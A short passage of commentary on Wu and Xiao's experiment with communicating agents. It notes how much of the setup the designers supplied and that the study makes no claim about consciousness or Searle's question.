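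The designers also supplied much of the setup here, including the echo, the penalty for speaking and a four-stage training schedule. The program assigned the private states as numbers, so the agents never had to perceive anything or form a category. The agents also did not invent a word like "I". They knew who was speaking from the channel on which a message arrived, and each symbol stood only for the value of the sender's state. Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious or that they satisfy any theory of consciousness. They deliberately set aside whether the agents experience anything, so their experiment does not help answer Searle's question.
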